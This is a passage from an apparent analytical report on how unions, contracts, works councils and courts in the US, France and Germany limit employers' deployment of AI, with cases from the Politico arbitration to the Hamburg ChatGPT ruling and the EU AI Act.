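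A promise of advance notice may also cover less than the union expects. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Arbitration/Job Posting (Arb.)* (2025) describes a dispute at Transdev Services unrelated to AI. The company's contract required it to send the union president any new policy or procedure ten days in advance. Transdev created a new supervisory job without telling the union, and the arbitrator upheld its right to do so, partly because a job is neither a policy nor a procedure. An employer with a similar contract could make the same argument about a piece of software.

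Most journalists do not have even these protections. About one in six at US news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, and another 41% said they would join one if they could, according to a Pew survey cited in the Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*. The same article describes the Board as underfunded and understaffed even before President Trump's shake-ups, so a complaint to it may not bring quick relief. A union whose contract includes rules on AI can go to a private arbitrator instead.

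### What Politico's contract required

The PEN Guild represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, which covers energy and the environment. It had about 270 members when the dispute reached a hearing. In 2024 the guild ratified its first contract, which was among the first in the US media to include enforceable rules on AI.

Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs, according to *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a statement from The NewsGuild, the PEN Guild's parent union. The union therefore does not have to argue that AI is a subject for bargaining, but it still has to show that a particular tool meets one of these conditions.

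The contract also requires any AI that Politico or its employees use to assist with newsgathering to comply with the company's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight". The rule, which MediaPost's *AI Fail* quotes in full, lists the collection, organisation, recording and maintenance of information as examples of newsgathering. It protects readers as well as staff, and the general duty to bargain would not have required Politico to agree to it.

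The dispute concerned two AI products. Live Summaries produced running coverage of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that autumn. Politico displayed this coverage prominently on its home page. Report Builder, which Politico developed with Capitol AI, launched in March 2025. It let subscribers to the expensive Politico Pro service generate policy reports of about 500 words, with headlines and citations to articles by named journalists.

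Both products made mistakes that an editor should have caught. Live Summaries used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union alleged in The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) that Politico removed these errors without publishing corrections. Report Builder stated that *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, was still law. It also invented lobbying causes for groups that do not exist and, according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*, confused politicians with one another.

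Politico did not require journalists to use either product. The journalists objected because the company had published unchecked AI text alongside their work or with citations to it, which could harm their reputations. Staff at Politico have also faced pressure to use AI. MediaPost quotes Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of Politico's owner, Axel Springer, as telling employees, "You only have to explain if you didn't use AI."

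### Management's defence and the arbitrator's ruling

At a hearing on 11 July 2025, Politico's managers argued that the newsroom's editorial standards did not apply to these experiments. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that Report Builder sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. When lawyers asked whether he would publish some of its error-filled reports on Politico's website, he said he would not, because their information and presentation did not reflect reality (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). MediaPost quotes a further reason from his testimony, that a report was "not an article".

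This defence has some force, because the oversight rule applies to newsgathering, and a program that writes a report from old articles when a subscriber asks for one is arguably a research product. News companies sell databases and other services that no reporter checks line by line. But the reports carried Politico's brand and cited its journalists, so subscribers had good reason to expect its usual accuracy. If management's argument had succeeded, the company could have avoided human oversight by giving the work to engineers and telling editors not to look at the results.

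Live Summaries is harder to place outside the newsroom, since it covered live political events on the home page. MediaPost describes the tool behind the summaries as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. According to the union, the arbitrator found that Politico published the summaries with no human editing. Either account is damaging for Politico, because editors who cannot read the text in time provide little oversight.

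The arbitrator ruled against Politico on 26 November 2025. According to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), The NewsGuild's parent union, Politico breached the contract by failing to give 60 days' notice so that the union could bargain, and by launching AI to perform tasks without human oversight. The arbitrator found "glaring errors" in Report Builder's output and concluded that "AI, as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". These findings come from the union's summaries, and a winning party tends to select the passages that most favour it.

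The arbitrator's phrase "as used in these instances" refers to particular products from 2024 and 2025 that ran without an editor. Newer models make fewer mistakes of some kinds, but Politico would have broken the notice rule even if every summary had been perfect, because it had not talked to the union before launching the tools.

### What the ruling left open

The ruling did not give individual journalists a right to refuse AI. If Politico gives notice of a new transcription tool, bargains in good faith and provides human oversight, it has met these terms of the contract and could tell a reporter who dislikes the tool to use it. The union may bargain for exemptions, but Politico does not have to grant them. The Hollywood screenwriters' contract, by contrast, protects individual writers from such an instruction.

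The arbitrator also did not decide that AI should be kept out of journalism. Ariel Wittenberg, who chairs the PEN Guild, had said before the hearing that the union was "not anti-AI". The union objected to how the company had introduced these products and to publishing their output without review.

The ruling does not bind other employers, because arbitrators interpret one contract at a time, although the union calls it a landmark precedent. A union with similar contract language could cite the Politico award to persuade another arbitrator. Union membership alone would not have let Law360's journalists rely on it. They would have needed comparable terms, or a successful claim that LexisNexis had broken its general duty to bargain.

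The two sides negotiated the remedy after the ruling. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The process took about 21 months from the union's first grievance in August 2024, and Report Builder was available for more than a year of that time. The agreement protects readers from two unreliable products, but Politico can still propose others if it follows the contract.

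### Withholding a byline

Journalists who cannot stop a publisher from using AI may still be able to refuse to put their names to the result. In October 2026, union members at two Ohio newspapers, the *Akron Beacon Journal* and the *Record-Courier*, announced that they would withhold their bylines from stories featuring the AI chatbot DeeperDive. USA Today Co., which owns both papers, had added the chatbot to their websites to summarise their coverage. The protest was to last 14 days from 28 October, a period that included the midterm elections.

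The staff were demanding that the company pause the chatbot DeeperDive and follow its own rule that a human must be involved before it publishes computer-generated content. According to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026), the chatbot had invented facts at papers across the chain. In one October case, when summarising an article, it replaced the name of a murder suspect with the name of the reporter who wrote the article. That mistake could seriously harm the reporter.

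A byline identifies who reported a story and who stands behind it. The Ohio journalists kept doing their jobs but withdrew their bylines from pages where a chatbot might misstate their work. Tawney Beans, who chairs the union in Akron, said they had a right to do this for reasons of journalistic integrity. The right is limited, because the company can still publish the article and run the chatbot, while the reporter loses credit for the work. It would also be of little use at Law360, where reporters who removed their bylines would still have to run their stories through the checker.

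McClatchy, which owns about 30 newspapers, gave some of its reporters no choice about being associated with AI. Staff at the *News Tribune* in Tacoma, Washington, noticed that the paper had published a second version of a colleague's story on the same website. AI had subtly rewritten whole paragraphs to appeal to readers outside the area. "It was a test that was happening with our work," the food reporter Kristine Sherred said in CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026). The company had not told the journalists about the test beforehand. Staff later found AI-written lists, based on their reporting, that sometimes got details slightly wrong.

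These journalists had not rejected the technology outright. Nicole Blanchard, an investigative reporter at McClatchy's *Idaho Statesman*, was both a union steward and one of the company's "AI champions", employees who encourage colleagues to try new tools. She had happily used AI to compile a list of a podcast's guests, but had found little else it was useful for. A journalist can choose AI for a tedious task and still object when the employer uses it to rewrite a finished story.

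### McClatchy and Reuters negotiate over human review

McClatchy's unions in the Pacific Northwest have sought protections like those Politico's journalists had. By January 2026 the company had provisionally agreed not to use generative AI for newsgathering such as interviewing sources. It would not put an AI ethics policy into the contract or set a rule for correcting AI's mistakes. It also crossed out a sentence requiring human direction and editorial review of anything generative AI created, and suggested adding the word "substantially" before "created".

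That word could exempt a lot. If AI rewrites every paragraph of a reporter's article, the company could still say that the reporter had substantially created it and publish the new version without review. The sidecar story might be an example. A policy outside the contract would be weaker still. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the *Idaho Statesman*, thought the AI policy at McClatchy's *Miami Herald* was not necessarily terrible, but said of the company, "they can change it anytime they like".

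McClatchy's staff were soon bargaining from a weaker position. In September 2026, the company cut as much as 30% of the staff at papers in Miami, Kentucky and the Pacific Northwest (Patton, 2026, *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI*). The *Idaho Statesman* lost even more, with ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors laid off (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*). At a meeting in November, executives told employees that the local journalism the company had long relied on was no longer a viable business (Keierleber, 2026, *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*). Local papers have been losing money and staff for years, so the timing does not prove that AI caused the cuts, but the cuts make it riskier for the remaining staff to refuse to use AI.

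The latest test of what a union can win is at Reuters, where the contract covering nearly 300 US media workers expired in December 2025. In November 2026 almost 96% of them took part in a strike vote, and 94% of those voted to authorise one. Pay was a major issue, but the union also said that management had rejected adequate human oversight of AI-generated content. The NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026) adds that the company had refused to reasonably compensate people who lose their jobs to AI, or to give staff a share of the money it makes by licensing their work to AI companies.

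The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 7 December, which averted the strike. *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that the agreement would raise pay by 12% over three years and includes new "guardrails" on AI. Their effect on reporters will depend largely on whether they require an editor to check AI text before Reuters publishes it, and whether they cover products that managers regard as outside the newsroom.

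## Film and television writers: a contract that forbids employers to require AI

Newsroom unions bargained mainly over notice and human review, and an employer that provides both can still tell a reporter to use AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, won a rarer protection in its contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. Since September 2023, the contract has forbidden studios to make a writer use generative AI to write a script. A studio may still give a writer an AI-written draft to rework.

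### What Article 72 says

The agreement's AI rules are in Article 72 (WGA, 2023). A company may not require a writer, "as a condition of employment", to use a generative AI program that produces what would count as "literary material" if a person had written it. That term covers outlines, treatments and dialogue as well as finished scripts, so a studio cannot require a writer to use ChatGPT even for just an outline.

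Companies may still require AI tools that do not generate written material, such as a program that detects plagiarism. A studio could therefore require a checker that only flagged sentences for bias. Law360's checker also suggested new wording, so it would be harder to fit within this exception. A program that summarises a writer's research is a less clear case, because it produces text but nothing like a script. The ban as worded probably does not cover it.

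Writers who want to use AI need the company's consent and must follow its policies on matters such as privacy and security. The company can refuse, for example because AI use might weaken its copyright. US copyright law protects only human authorship, so the company might be unable to stop others from copying an AI-written script.

### A studio hands over an AI draft

Writers feared in 2023 that studios would generate screenplays with AI and hire writers to rewrite them, because revising a script pays much less than originating one, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). If such a screenplay has not been published or filmed, Article 72 requires the studio to tell the writer that AI produced it, and to pay and credit the writer as if the AI draft did not exist.

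| | Draft by an earlier writer | Unpublished draft by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay for the new writer | Rewrite fee | Full screenplay fee, plus a supplement for starting without assigned material |
| Screen credit | The earlier draft counts | The AI draft does not count as source material |
| Separated rights | The earlier writer may hold them | The AI draft cannot disqualify the new writer |

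Separated rights are those that the writer of an original story keeps even though the studio owns the script, such as the right to payment for sequels. If the studio hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, it owes the second writer only the ordinary rewrite fee, and the first writer's script counts towards the credits.

Credit also affects residuals, the payments writers receive when a programme is reused. Before the 2026 agreement, television writers whose episode was based on source material got about two-thirds of the full residual. For an hour-long episode on one of the largest streaming services, that meant about $23,200 in the first year instead of $33,500, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. If AI output had counted as source material, a studio could have saved the difference by generating a short story before hiring a writer.

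The writer in this example can refuse to use ChatGPT for the rewrite. But Article 72 does not give the writer a right to refuse the AI draft, and it expressly allows the company to instruct the writer to work from it. A freelance writer can turn down the job and lose the fee, while one already under contract might breach it by refusing. The main protection against writers becoming editors of machine drafts is therefore financial, since the studio saves nothing on the minimum fee by using AI.

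This protection is weaker for established writers, who negotiate fees well above the minimum, because a studio could offer them less on the grounds that a draft already exists. The pay and credit rules also don't cover AI material that someone has already published, such as an AI-written novel. Companies have promised not to publish AI material to evade the rules, but the Guild would have to prove that evasion was the purpose.

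### Where the protection stops

Article 72 stops a studio from requiring AI use but not from preferring writers who like it. Screenwriters mostly work from job to job, so a producer can hire someone more enthusiastic about AI next time, and the writer who missed out may never learn why. A producer could also set a deadline that is hard to meet without AI. A studio that told candidates they had to use ChatGPT to get the job would clearly break the rule, but the Guild would find it much harder to challenge a studio that asked candidates how they felt about AI and hired the most enthusiastic.

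The Guild asks members to report requests to use AI as well as orders, which could help it notice pressure that falls short of an order. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also advises writers to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, because a transcript amounts to leaving behind written material for free. A writer trying to sell an idea may find it awkward to refuse the buyer.

The duty to disclose AI material is narrower in the contract than in the Guild's guidance. The Guild tells members that a company must disclose if any material it gives them contains AI-generated text. Article 72 imposes the duty when the company instructs a writer to use AI material as the basis for a script. An executive who sends a writer AI-written notes on a draft could therefore argue that the duty does not apply.

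Coverage depends more on the employer and the type of work than on union membership. A company that has signed the agreement must apply it to newcomers who have not yet joined the Guild. A screenwriter at a company that has not signed lacks this protection, as does a copywriter in a studio's marketing department.

Article 72 also does not forbid a studio from filming an AI-generated script that no writer has worked on. Before the strike, the Guild had demanded that AI not write or rewrite literary material, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Under the contract, AI is instead not considered a writer, and its output is not considered literary material. Studios still have reasons to employ writers, including copyright and the agreement's minimum staffing rules for television series.

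### What changed in 2026

The current agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030. It kept all the 2023 protections and amended only the last paragraph of Article 72 (WGA, 2026). A company must now notify the Guild in writing if an outside business pays it for a licence to train a public, commercial AI system on writers' scripts. The Guild can ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

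According to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026), studios did not agree to pay writers for this use. The notice duty also does not apply when a studio trains its own system on scripts or licenses the scripts to an affiliated company. In 2023 the Guild demanded a ban on training AI with its members' work. The two agreements do not prohibit such training, but they leave writers free to argue in court that it is unlawful.

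### Performers and digital replicas

The performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, was more concerned about digital replicas, which are AI copies of a performer's voice or likeness. A producer may create one by scanning the performer's body. The union struck for 118 days in 2023, according to TV Technology's *SAG-AFTRA National Board Approves Tentative Agreement*, and won detailed rules on consent.

According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, a producer must give a performer at least 48 hours' notice before scanning them to make a replica, or notice at the time of hiring if that is later. The producer must get the performer's consent to both the scan and the use of the replica, and must give a "reasonably specific description" of that use. The consent must stand out from the rest of the contract, and the performer must sign or initial it separately. For a television series, the producer must identify each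 episode in which the replica will appear and describe what it will do there. Using the replica in another project, or in a different way, generally requires new consent.

Performers therefore get much better information than most employees whose employers introduce AI. But a producer can refuse to hire someone who will not agree to a scan. SAG-AFTRA acknowledges this and argues that producers were already making scans a condition of employment, only less openly. Performers now learn about the scan before they take the job, when they can still look for other work, instead of on set. The union's 2024 contract for network television reflects the same compromise. Its consent rule applies when a producer "requires" a performer to help create a replica (SAG-AFTRA, 2024).

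Performers are in a stronger position after the first job. A producer who wants to put an existing replica in a second film must ask again, and the performer can then refuse without losing the first role. The 2025 contract for commercials gives performers less protection. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an advertiser can get consent in advance for commercials for which it has not yet hired the performer. The later commercials must be for the same product line, and their production must start within the period in which the original commercial may run. A performer could therefore have to agree to later commercials to get the first.

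The 2026 film and television contract requires producers to have an "articulable business reason" for requesting a scan of a performer, though they need not volunteer it. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) also describes new protection for replicas made from ordinary footage rather than a scan. From July 2027, new productions will need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. During a strike, producers may not use a replica if its use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work, which stops them from using copies of the strikers to keep filming. Screen Daily reports that 91.4% voted to ratify the contract, which also binds the performers who voted against it.

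Performers have less power to refuse if the producer can use an invented, AI-generated performer instead. Under the 2026 contract, producers must first bargain with the union and show that such a "synthetic" adds significant value beyond what a replica of a real performer could offer. If they break these rules, the union can seek damages larger than a human performer's pay. But the contract does not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, so an arbitrator may have to decide what it means.

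### The studios' position and the few public tests

When the writers' strike began in May 2023, the studios thought it was too early to negotiate over AI and preferred to wait until 2026, Fortune (2023) reported. In 2026, they took a similar position on synthetic performers. A proposed charge for using such performers was called the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Studio sources told TheWrap that the charge was a nonstarter because the use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

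The studios reasonably worry about committing for years to rules on technology that is changing quickly. A ban written with ChatGPT in mind could prevent them from requiring a much better tool in 2029. But Article 72 lets willing writers use that tool with the company's permission, so the studio loses only the power to compel the others. If the Guild had put off the ban and studios had spent three years making AI a normal part of the job, the Guild would have had to bargain to remove an established practice.

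There is little public evidence of how well the writers' clause works. In guidance updated in November 2026, the Guild promises strong enforcement but cites no case in which it has enforced Article 72. Studios may be complying, or the parties may be settling complaints privately. Writers who need the same studios to hire them again also have a reason to keep quiet about pressure to use AI. SAG-AFTRA believes that older small-print clauses giving producers a performer's "simulated likeness and voice" are void, but it acknowledged in its FAQ that no arbitrator had ruled on them.

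A dispute over a video game shows why one person's consent may not be enough. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board against a subsidiary of Epic Games, which had used AI to recreate the late James Earl Jones's voice for Darth Vader in *Fortnite*. Jones's family had agreed, but the union complained that the company had replaced human performers' work without bargaining. The family's consent to the use of his voice could not speak for other actors who might have played the part.

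### Why the writers could win this clause

Writers were on strike for nearly five months, until the Guild allowed them to return to work on 27 September 2023, as DLA Piper (2023) reported. Performers joined them in July, which shut down most scripted production in the US. The major studios also bargain together, so none had to worry that accepting the clause would put it at a disadvantage to a rival.

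The studios probably also lost little by agreeing to the ban on compulsory AI. In 2023 they were not relying on AI to write scripts, and the copyright risk already gave them a reason to be cautious. They conceded less on AI training, where scripts they already owned could be valuable to AI companies.

By 2026 the writers had other priorities. The industry had fewer jobs, and rising medical costs had strained the Guild's health fund, which WGA describes as a key focus of the negotiations. The agreement should bring the fund at least $321 million in additional contributions over four years. WGA East says the negotiating committee accepted a four-year term, a year longer than the last one, to get the increases the fund needed. The AI rules may therefore stay the same until 2030, even if the technology changes a great deal.

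Most workers have far less leverage than screenwriters. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the US belong to a union, and their unions usually bargain with one employer at a time, as the journalists at Law360 and Politico did. An employee could ask for a similar clause in an individual contract, but an employer that can easily find a replacement has little reason to agree. Screenwriters also benefit because studios need human authors to secure copyright. An insurer that tells its claims handlers to use AI has no comparable reason to let them keep writing their own letters.

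## France and Germany: when staff representatives must be consulted first

In France and Germany, elected staff representatives have legal rights over new technology without having to strike for them, as Hollywood's writers did to win a say over AI. French judges have enforced those rights by halting the use of AI tools that staff had already started using. German law goes further and requires the representatives' agreement on some matters. However, the employer won an early case about ChatGPT because it had left staff to use their own accounts.

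### Information, consultation and co-determination

A duty to consult requires an employer to hear staff representatives' response to its plans before going ahead, whereas a duty to inform only requires it to tell them the plans. The French Labour Code requires the employer to give the works council (*comité social et économique*) precise written information and enough time to study it, and then to explain what it has done about the council's opinion. The employer can still reject that opinion. The council normally has one month to respond, or two if it appoints an expert. The law treats silence as a negative opinion, so the council cannot stall a project by refusing to give one.

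The council's rights depend on what the tool does. French employers need only inform it about automated systems for managing personnel, but those with at least 50 staff must consult it about new technologies and any means of monitoring staff.

Where a German works council has a right of co-determination, the employer cannot act without its agreement. If the two cannot agree, either can go to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision replaces the agreement, even if it goes against the works council. The American duty to bargain lies between consultation and co-determination, since a US employer must negotiate but may impose its last offer at an impasse.

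### The Nanterre order of February 2025

*Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes a company that tried to avoid consulting its works council. In January 2024 the company told the council it planned to deploy several AI applications. The council repeatedly asked to be consulted, but the company thought informing it was enough. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. In November the council went back to court, complaining that the company had put the tools into use without waiting for its opinion.

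The employer was the insurer MetLife Europe, according to the heading of a copy, anonymously posted online, of the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's order *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company* (2025). A summary posted with the copy lists five tools, including the video generator Synthesia.

The company argued that it was still testing the tools and had not yet deployed them. The Nanterre court rejected this on 14 February 2025. According to Ogletree Deakins' summary of the ruling, the pilot had run for several months, and all the employees concerned had used the tools at least partially. The judge held that this was a first implementation and went beyond the simple experiment needed to prepare a proposal. A pilot can therefore legally count as deployment even if the employer never announces a launch.

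It is less clear whether the pilot's length or the number of participants mattered more. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* emphasises the months of use. A brief trial with a few volunteers, to help management choose between products, would probably still need no consultation. A Paris judge made a similar distinction in January 2024, in a case about a platform that recorded how long employees spent on each task. That employer also called its project an experiment, but it had to consult because it had already decided to introduce a new system.

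The company in the Nanterre case also argued that the consultation was over, because the council's two months had run out and it was therefore deemed to have given a negative opinion. The judge rejected this argument because the case had to be decided on the situation on the day the council sued, about a week before the deadline.

The judge ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation closed, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for non-compliance, and to pay the council €5,000 in provisional damages. The Cour de cassation (2024), France's highest court for such disputes, had confirmed three months earlier that judges may suspend a measure when an employer has failed to consult.

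The suspension lasted only until the council gave its opinion. The company could then switch the tools back on, even if the council opposed them. Consulting the council first still matters, because an employer that has already paid for a tool and built it into everyone's work is much less likely to change its plans.

### How later French rulings drew the line

In July 2025 a court in Créteil, south-east of Paris, became the first to rely expressly on the introduction of new technologies as the ground for requiring consultation, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*. The journalists' union SNJ describes what appears to be the same case, in which the publisher Infopro Digital had told its works councils that generative AI was not a new technology. The court ordered the company to disable every generative AI tool it had given staff until it had finished consulting the councils, or pay €1,000 a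 day.

A judge at the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris then reached opposite results on two tools at France Télévisions, the public broadcaster (*Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025*, 2025). The first tool, Mediagen, gave staff secure access to commercial AI models and let them build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since spring 2024, and the company planned to offer it to everyone. Management said that use was optional and that staff were already visiting public AI sites from their work computers, but the judge decided that the company should have consulted staff representatives anyway. The law requires consultation when a new technology could affect workers, even if the effect would not be major, and the judge noted that AI might reduce their autonomy or intensify their work. France Télévisions had to suspend the rollout or pay €1,500 a day.

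The second tool was a chatbot that answered human resources questions. The company had consulted the council about the original version in 2022, and in 2025 it replaced the chatbot's technology with a large language model. The judge considered this an upgrade that needed no new consultation. Representatives had worried that the chatbot might misstate the rules and lead employees to give up their rights. The judge replied that the old version, which was right about 85% of the time, already carried that risk. The judge underestimated the change, because a language model can make up a wrong answer that sounds convincing.

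The ruling closest to an AI mandate concerned CS Group, a software company with 2,241 employees. It planned to replace a program that staff in two business units used to record their skills and produce CVs. In court it argued that the old program already used AI, which the judge accepted, and that staff would be free not to use the replacements. But the minutes of a meeting with the council showed that management had not presented use as optional and had called adoption "inevitable", according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026). The new tools would cover the whole workforce, and managers would use the data in annual appraisals and to assign people to projects. The judge ordered a consultation and suspended the rollout in the meantime. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* concludes that a tool's effects on staff now matter more than whether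 its technology is new. On that reasoning, an employer that enforces AI use through appraisals will struggle to argue that it need not consult.

The penalties in that case were small. CS Group risked €500 a day for up to 90 days on each of the two orders, or €45,000 per order. A large company in a hurry might be willing to pay that, although obstructing a works council is also a criminal offence in France.

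Two weeks later, a Paris court ruled for an employer that had offered Microsoft's Copilot assistant to volunteers for four months. The trial was temporary, the company had not yet decided whether to adopt the tool, and the likely effect on working conditions was very limited. The judge added that higher productivity does not in itself endanger employees' health. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* approves of the result but notes that the council had argued only that Copilot was a major change to working conditions, without relying on the separate rule about new technologies. CMS thinks the council would have lost under either rule. That is uncertain, because the France Télévisions judge had set a lower threshold for consultation under the new technologies rule.

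On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal sided with a works council and suspended an employer's AI tools until the consultation was complete, according to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026). An appeal ruling carries more weight than the earlier orders, which single judges issued in urgent proceedings.

Unions continue to bring complaints. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reports that on 30 September the CFE-CGC, which represents managers at the Paris transport operator RATP, accused the company of deploying AI without consulting staff representatives. The union issued a formal warning that obliges management to meet it within five working days. Staff elections were due three weeks later, so the union also had a reason to act publicly.

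### Hamburg: ChatGPT on private accounts

In the German case, a global manufacturer of medical technology let staff use ChatGPT and similar tools for work if they wished, through private accounts and at their own expense, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The company also published guidelines and a manual, and Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) describes it as encouraging use. The works council asked the Hamburg labour court for an urgent injunction to prohibit the tools and have the guidelines removed from the intranet, but the court refused on 16 January 2024.

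The works council relied on section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, which lists the matters that need its agreement. According to LexBlog, three were in dispute: rules on employees' conduct (number 1), technical devices that monitor their behaviour or performance (number 6), and health protection (number 7). German courts apply number 1 to rules about how people behave towards one another and the company, such as dress codes, but not to instructions about how to do the work. The court treated the ChatGPT guidelines as work instructions and saw no specific danger to health.

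The works council's best argument was about monitoring, because ChatGPT records what people type. But that record was in the employee's private account with OpenAI, where the employer could not see it. Bird & Bird stress that use was voluntary and took place entirely in a web browser. Browsers also log the sites people visit, but the company and its works council already had an agreement about browsers. Staff had to label work they had produced with AI, so the employer learned something about their use, but they supplied that information themselves and no device collected it.

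The arrangement that kept the works council out had drawbacks for staff, who paid for the tool and were responsible for what they typed into a private account. France Télévisions built Mediagen partly to stop company data leaking through staff's use of public AI sites, and it had to consult staff representatives because it was supplying the tool. An employer that provides a safer tool may therefore face more legal duties than one that leaves staff to manage by themselves.

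Ulrike Schulke and Pia Papke, whose law firm obtained the decision, call it the first on the question in *Germany*. A lower court issued it in urgent proceedings, and it does not bind other courts. Buse's *ChatGPT & co. at work* reads it too broadly, concluding that company rules on generative AI basically need no works council agreement. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) limits the ruling to employers that supply no AI systems of their own and do not require staff to use AI.

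### A compulsory tool that keeps logs

MedTech, the Chinese company that required 200 queries a month, would have found it much harder to impose that requirement in Hamburg, because its assistant ran on a company system that recorded every query under the employee's name. Section 87 refers to devices "designed" to monitor staff, but the Federal Labour Court has long applied it to any device capable of doing so, whatever the employer intends. A German employer would therefore need the works council's agreement before introducing such a tool, even if the employer promised never to look at the logs.

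A system of fines for missing the quota would generally need the works council's agreement as a rule on conduct, and a bonus for heavy AI users would fall under the pay provisions of section 87. Section 94 also requires agreement on general appraisal criteria, which could include AI use.

If the employer went ahead anyway, the works council could ask a court to stop it. German courts also generally treat an instruction that disadvantages staff as unenforceable if the employer skipped co-determination, so an employee could ignore the quota without breaching the contract.

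An employer would not necessarily need the works council's agreement to make staff use AI. An instruction to draft reports with AI is about how to do the work, so if the tool kept no record of individuals, the works council might have only its weaker rights under section 90. Since 2021 that section has expressly required employers to inform the works council about planned uses of AI and discuss the effects with it. The works council's power over a mandate therefore comes mostly from its power over monitoring. It could agree to the assistant on condition that managers see only department totals. The employer could still tell everyone to use the assistant, but would have no individual figures to enforce a quota with.

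These rights help only where staff have elected a works council, and fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have one. Public employees come under different laws. The federal law on their staff councils omits the AI provisions. Zöllner (2024) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that some observers want parliament to add them, but questions whether the omission leaves those employees with weaker rights.

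### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those used to recruit staff, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to someone's behaviour or traits, or evaluate performance. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

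A chatbot that helps staff write emails is not high-risk merely because the employer makes it compulsory. The employer would have to inform staff under this rule if it used AI to judge their work from their prompts, but a simple count of log-ins might not involve AI. The Act therefore does little for most employees who face a usage quota. It also leaves stronger national rights in place, since the duty to inform applies "without affecting any existing rights of workers", according to the preamble as quoted by Ogletree Deakins.

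From February 2025 the Act also required employers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI have enough "AI literacy" to understand it. The European Commission later proposed to soften this duty. Even under the original wording, staff could at most use the duty to support a request for training, and it gave them no right to refuse the tool.

### Whether representatives can consent for everyone

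The argument for letting representatives agree on employees' behalf starts from unequal power. An employee who refuses alone risks a bad appraisal or dismissal, while the employer loses very little. A works council can refuse without exposing any one person, and its members have special protection against dismissal. It can also bring in an expert to examine software that few employees could assess themselves. Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone, since a company cannot easily run a separate logging system for each employee. An elected body has a better claim to make those decisions than management alone.

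But a collective decision binds people who opposed it. A German works agreement applies directly to nearly all employees in the workplace, including those who voted for other candidates. Representatives may also give up something that matters mainly to a minority. For example, an engineering firm's works council might accept AI translation in return for a promise of no layoffs. Most employees would gain from the deal, but the firm's few translators would then spend their days correcting machine drafts.

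One reply is that citizens also live under laws they voted against, and few people think each law needs every citizen's consent. This is a good defence of the works council's authority, but it still means that the translators had a fair say in a decision that went against them, not that they consented. A fair say may be enough if consent matters because it protects people from arbitrary treatment. But a colleague's vote cannot replace a person's own consent if consent matters because certain things, such as who may read their prompts, are for each person to decide.

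German law requires both employers and works councils to protect employees' personality rights, and courts can strike down agreements that do not. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court rejected a conciliation committee's decision that would have let an insurer continuously record its claims handlers' work.

The case for collective consent is weaker in France, where the works council's opinion on AI does not bind the employer. After the Nanterre order, the council could have objected to every tool and the company could still have switched them all back on. Consultation may improve a plan, but if the employer proceeds over the council's objection, nobody has consented on the employees' behalf.

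Collective negotiation can also secure an individual choice. The Writers Guild bargained for a rule that lets each writer refuse to use AI, and a works council could likewise accept a tool on condition that its use stays voluntary. Few employees could negotiate that option alone. It works well for drafting, where one person can write without AI while a colleague uses it, but not when the employer rebuilds a whole process around the software, because an employee who opts out may have no work left to do without it.

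## European data protection law: why an employee's consent seldom counts

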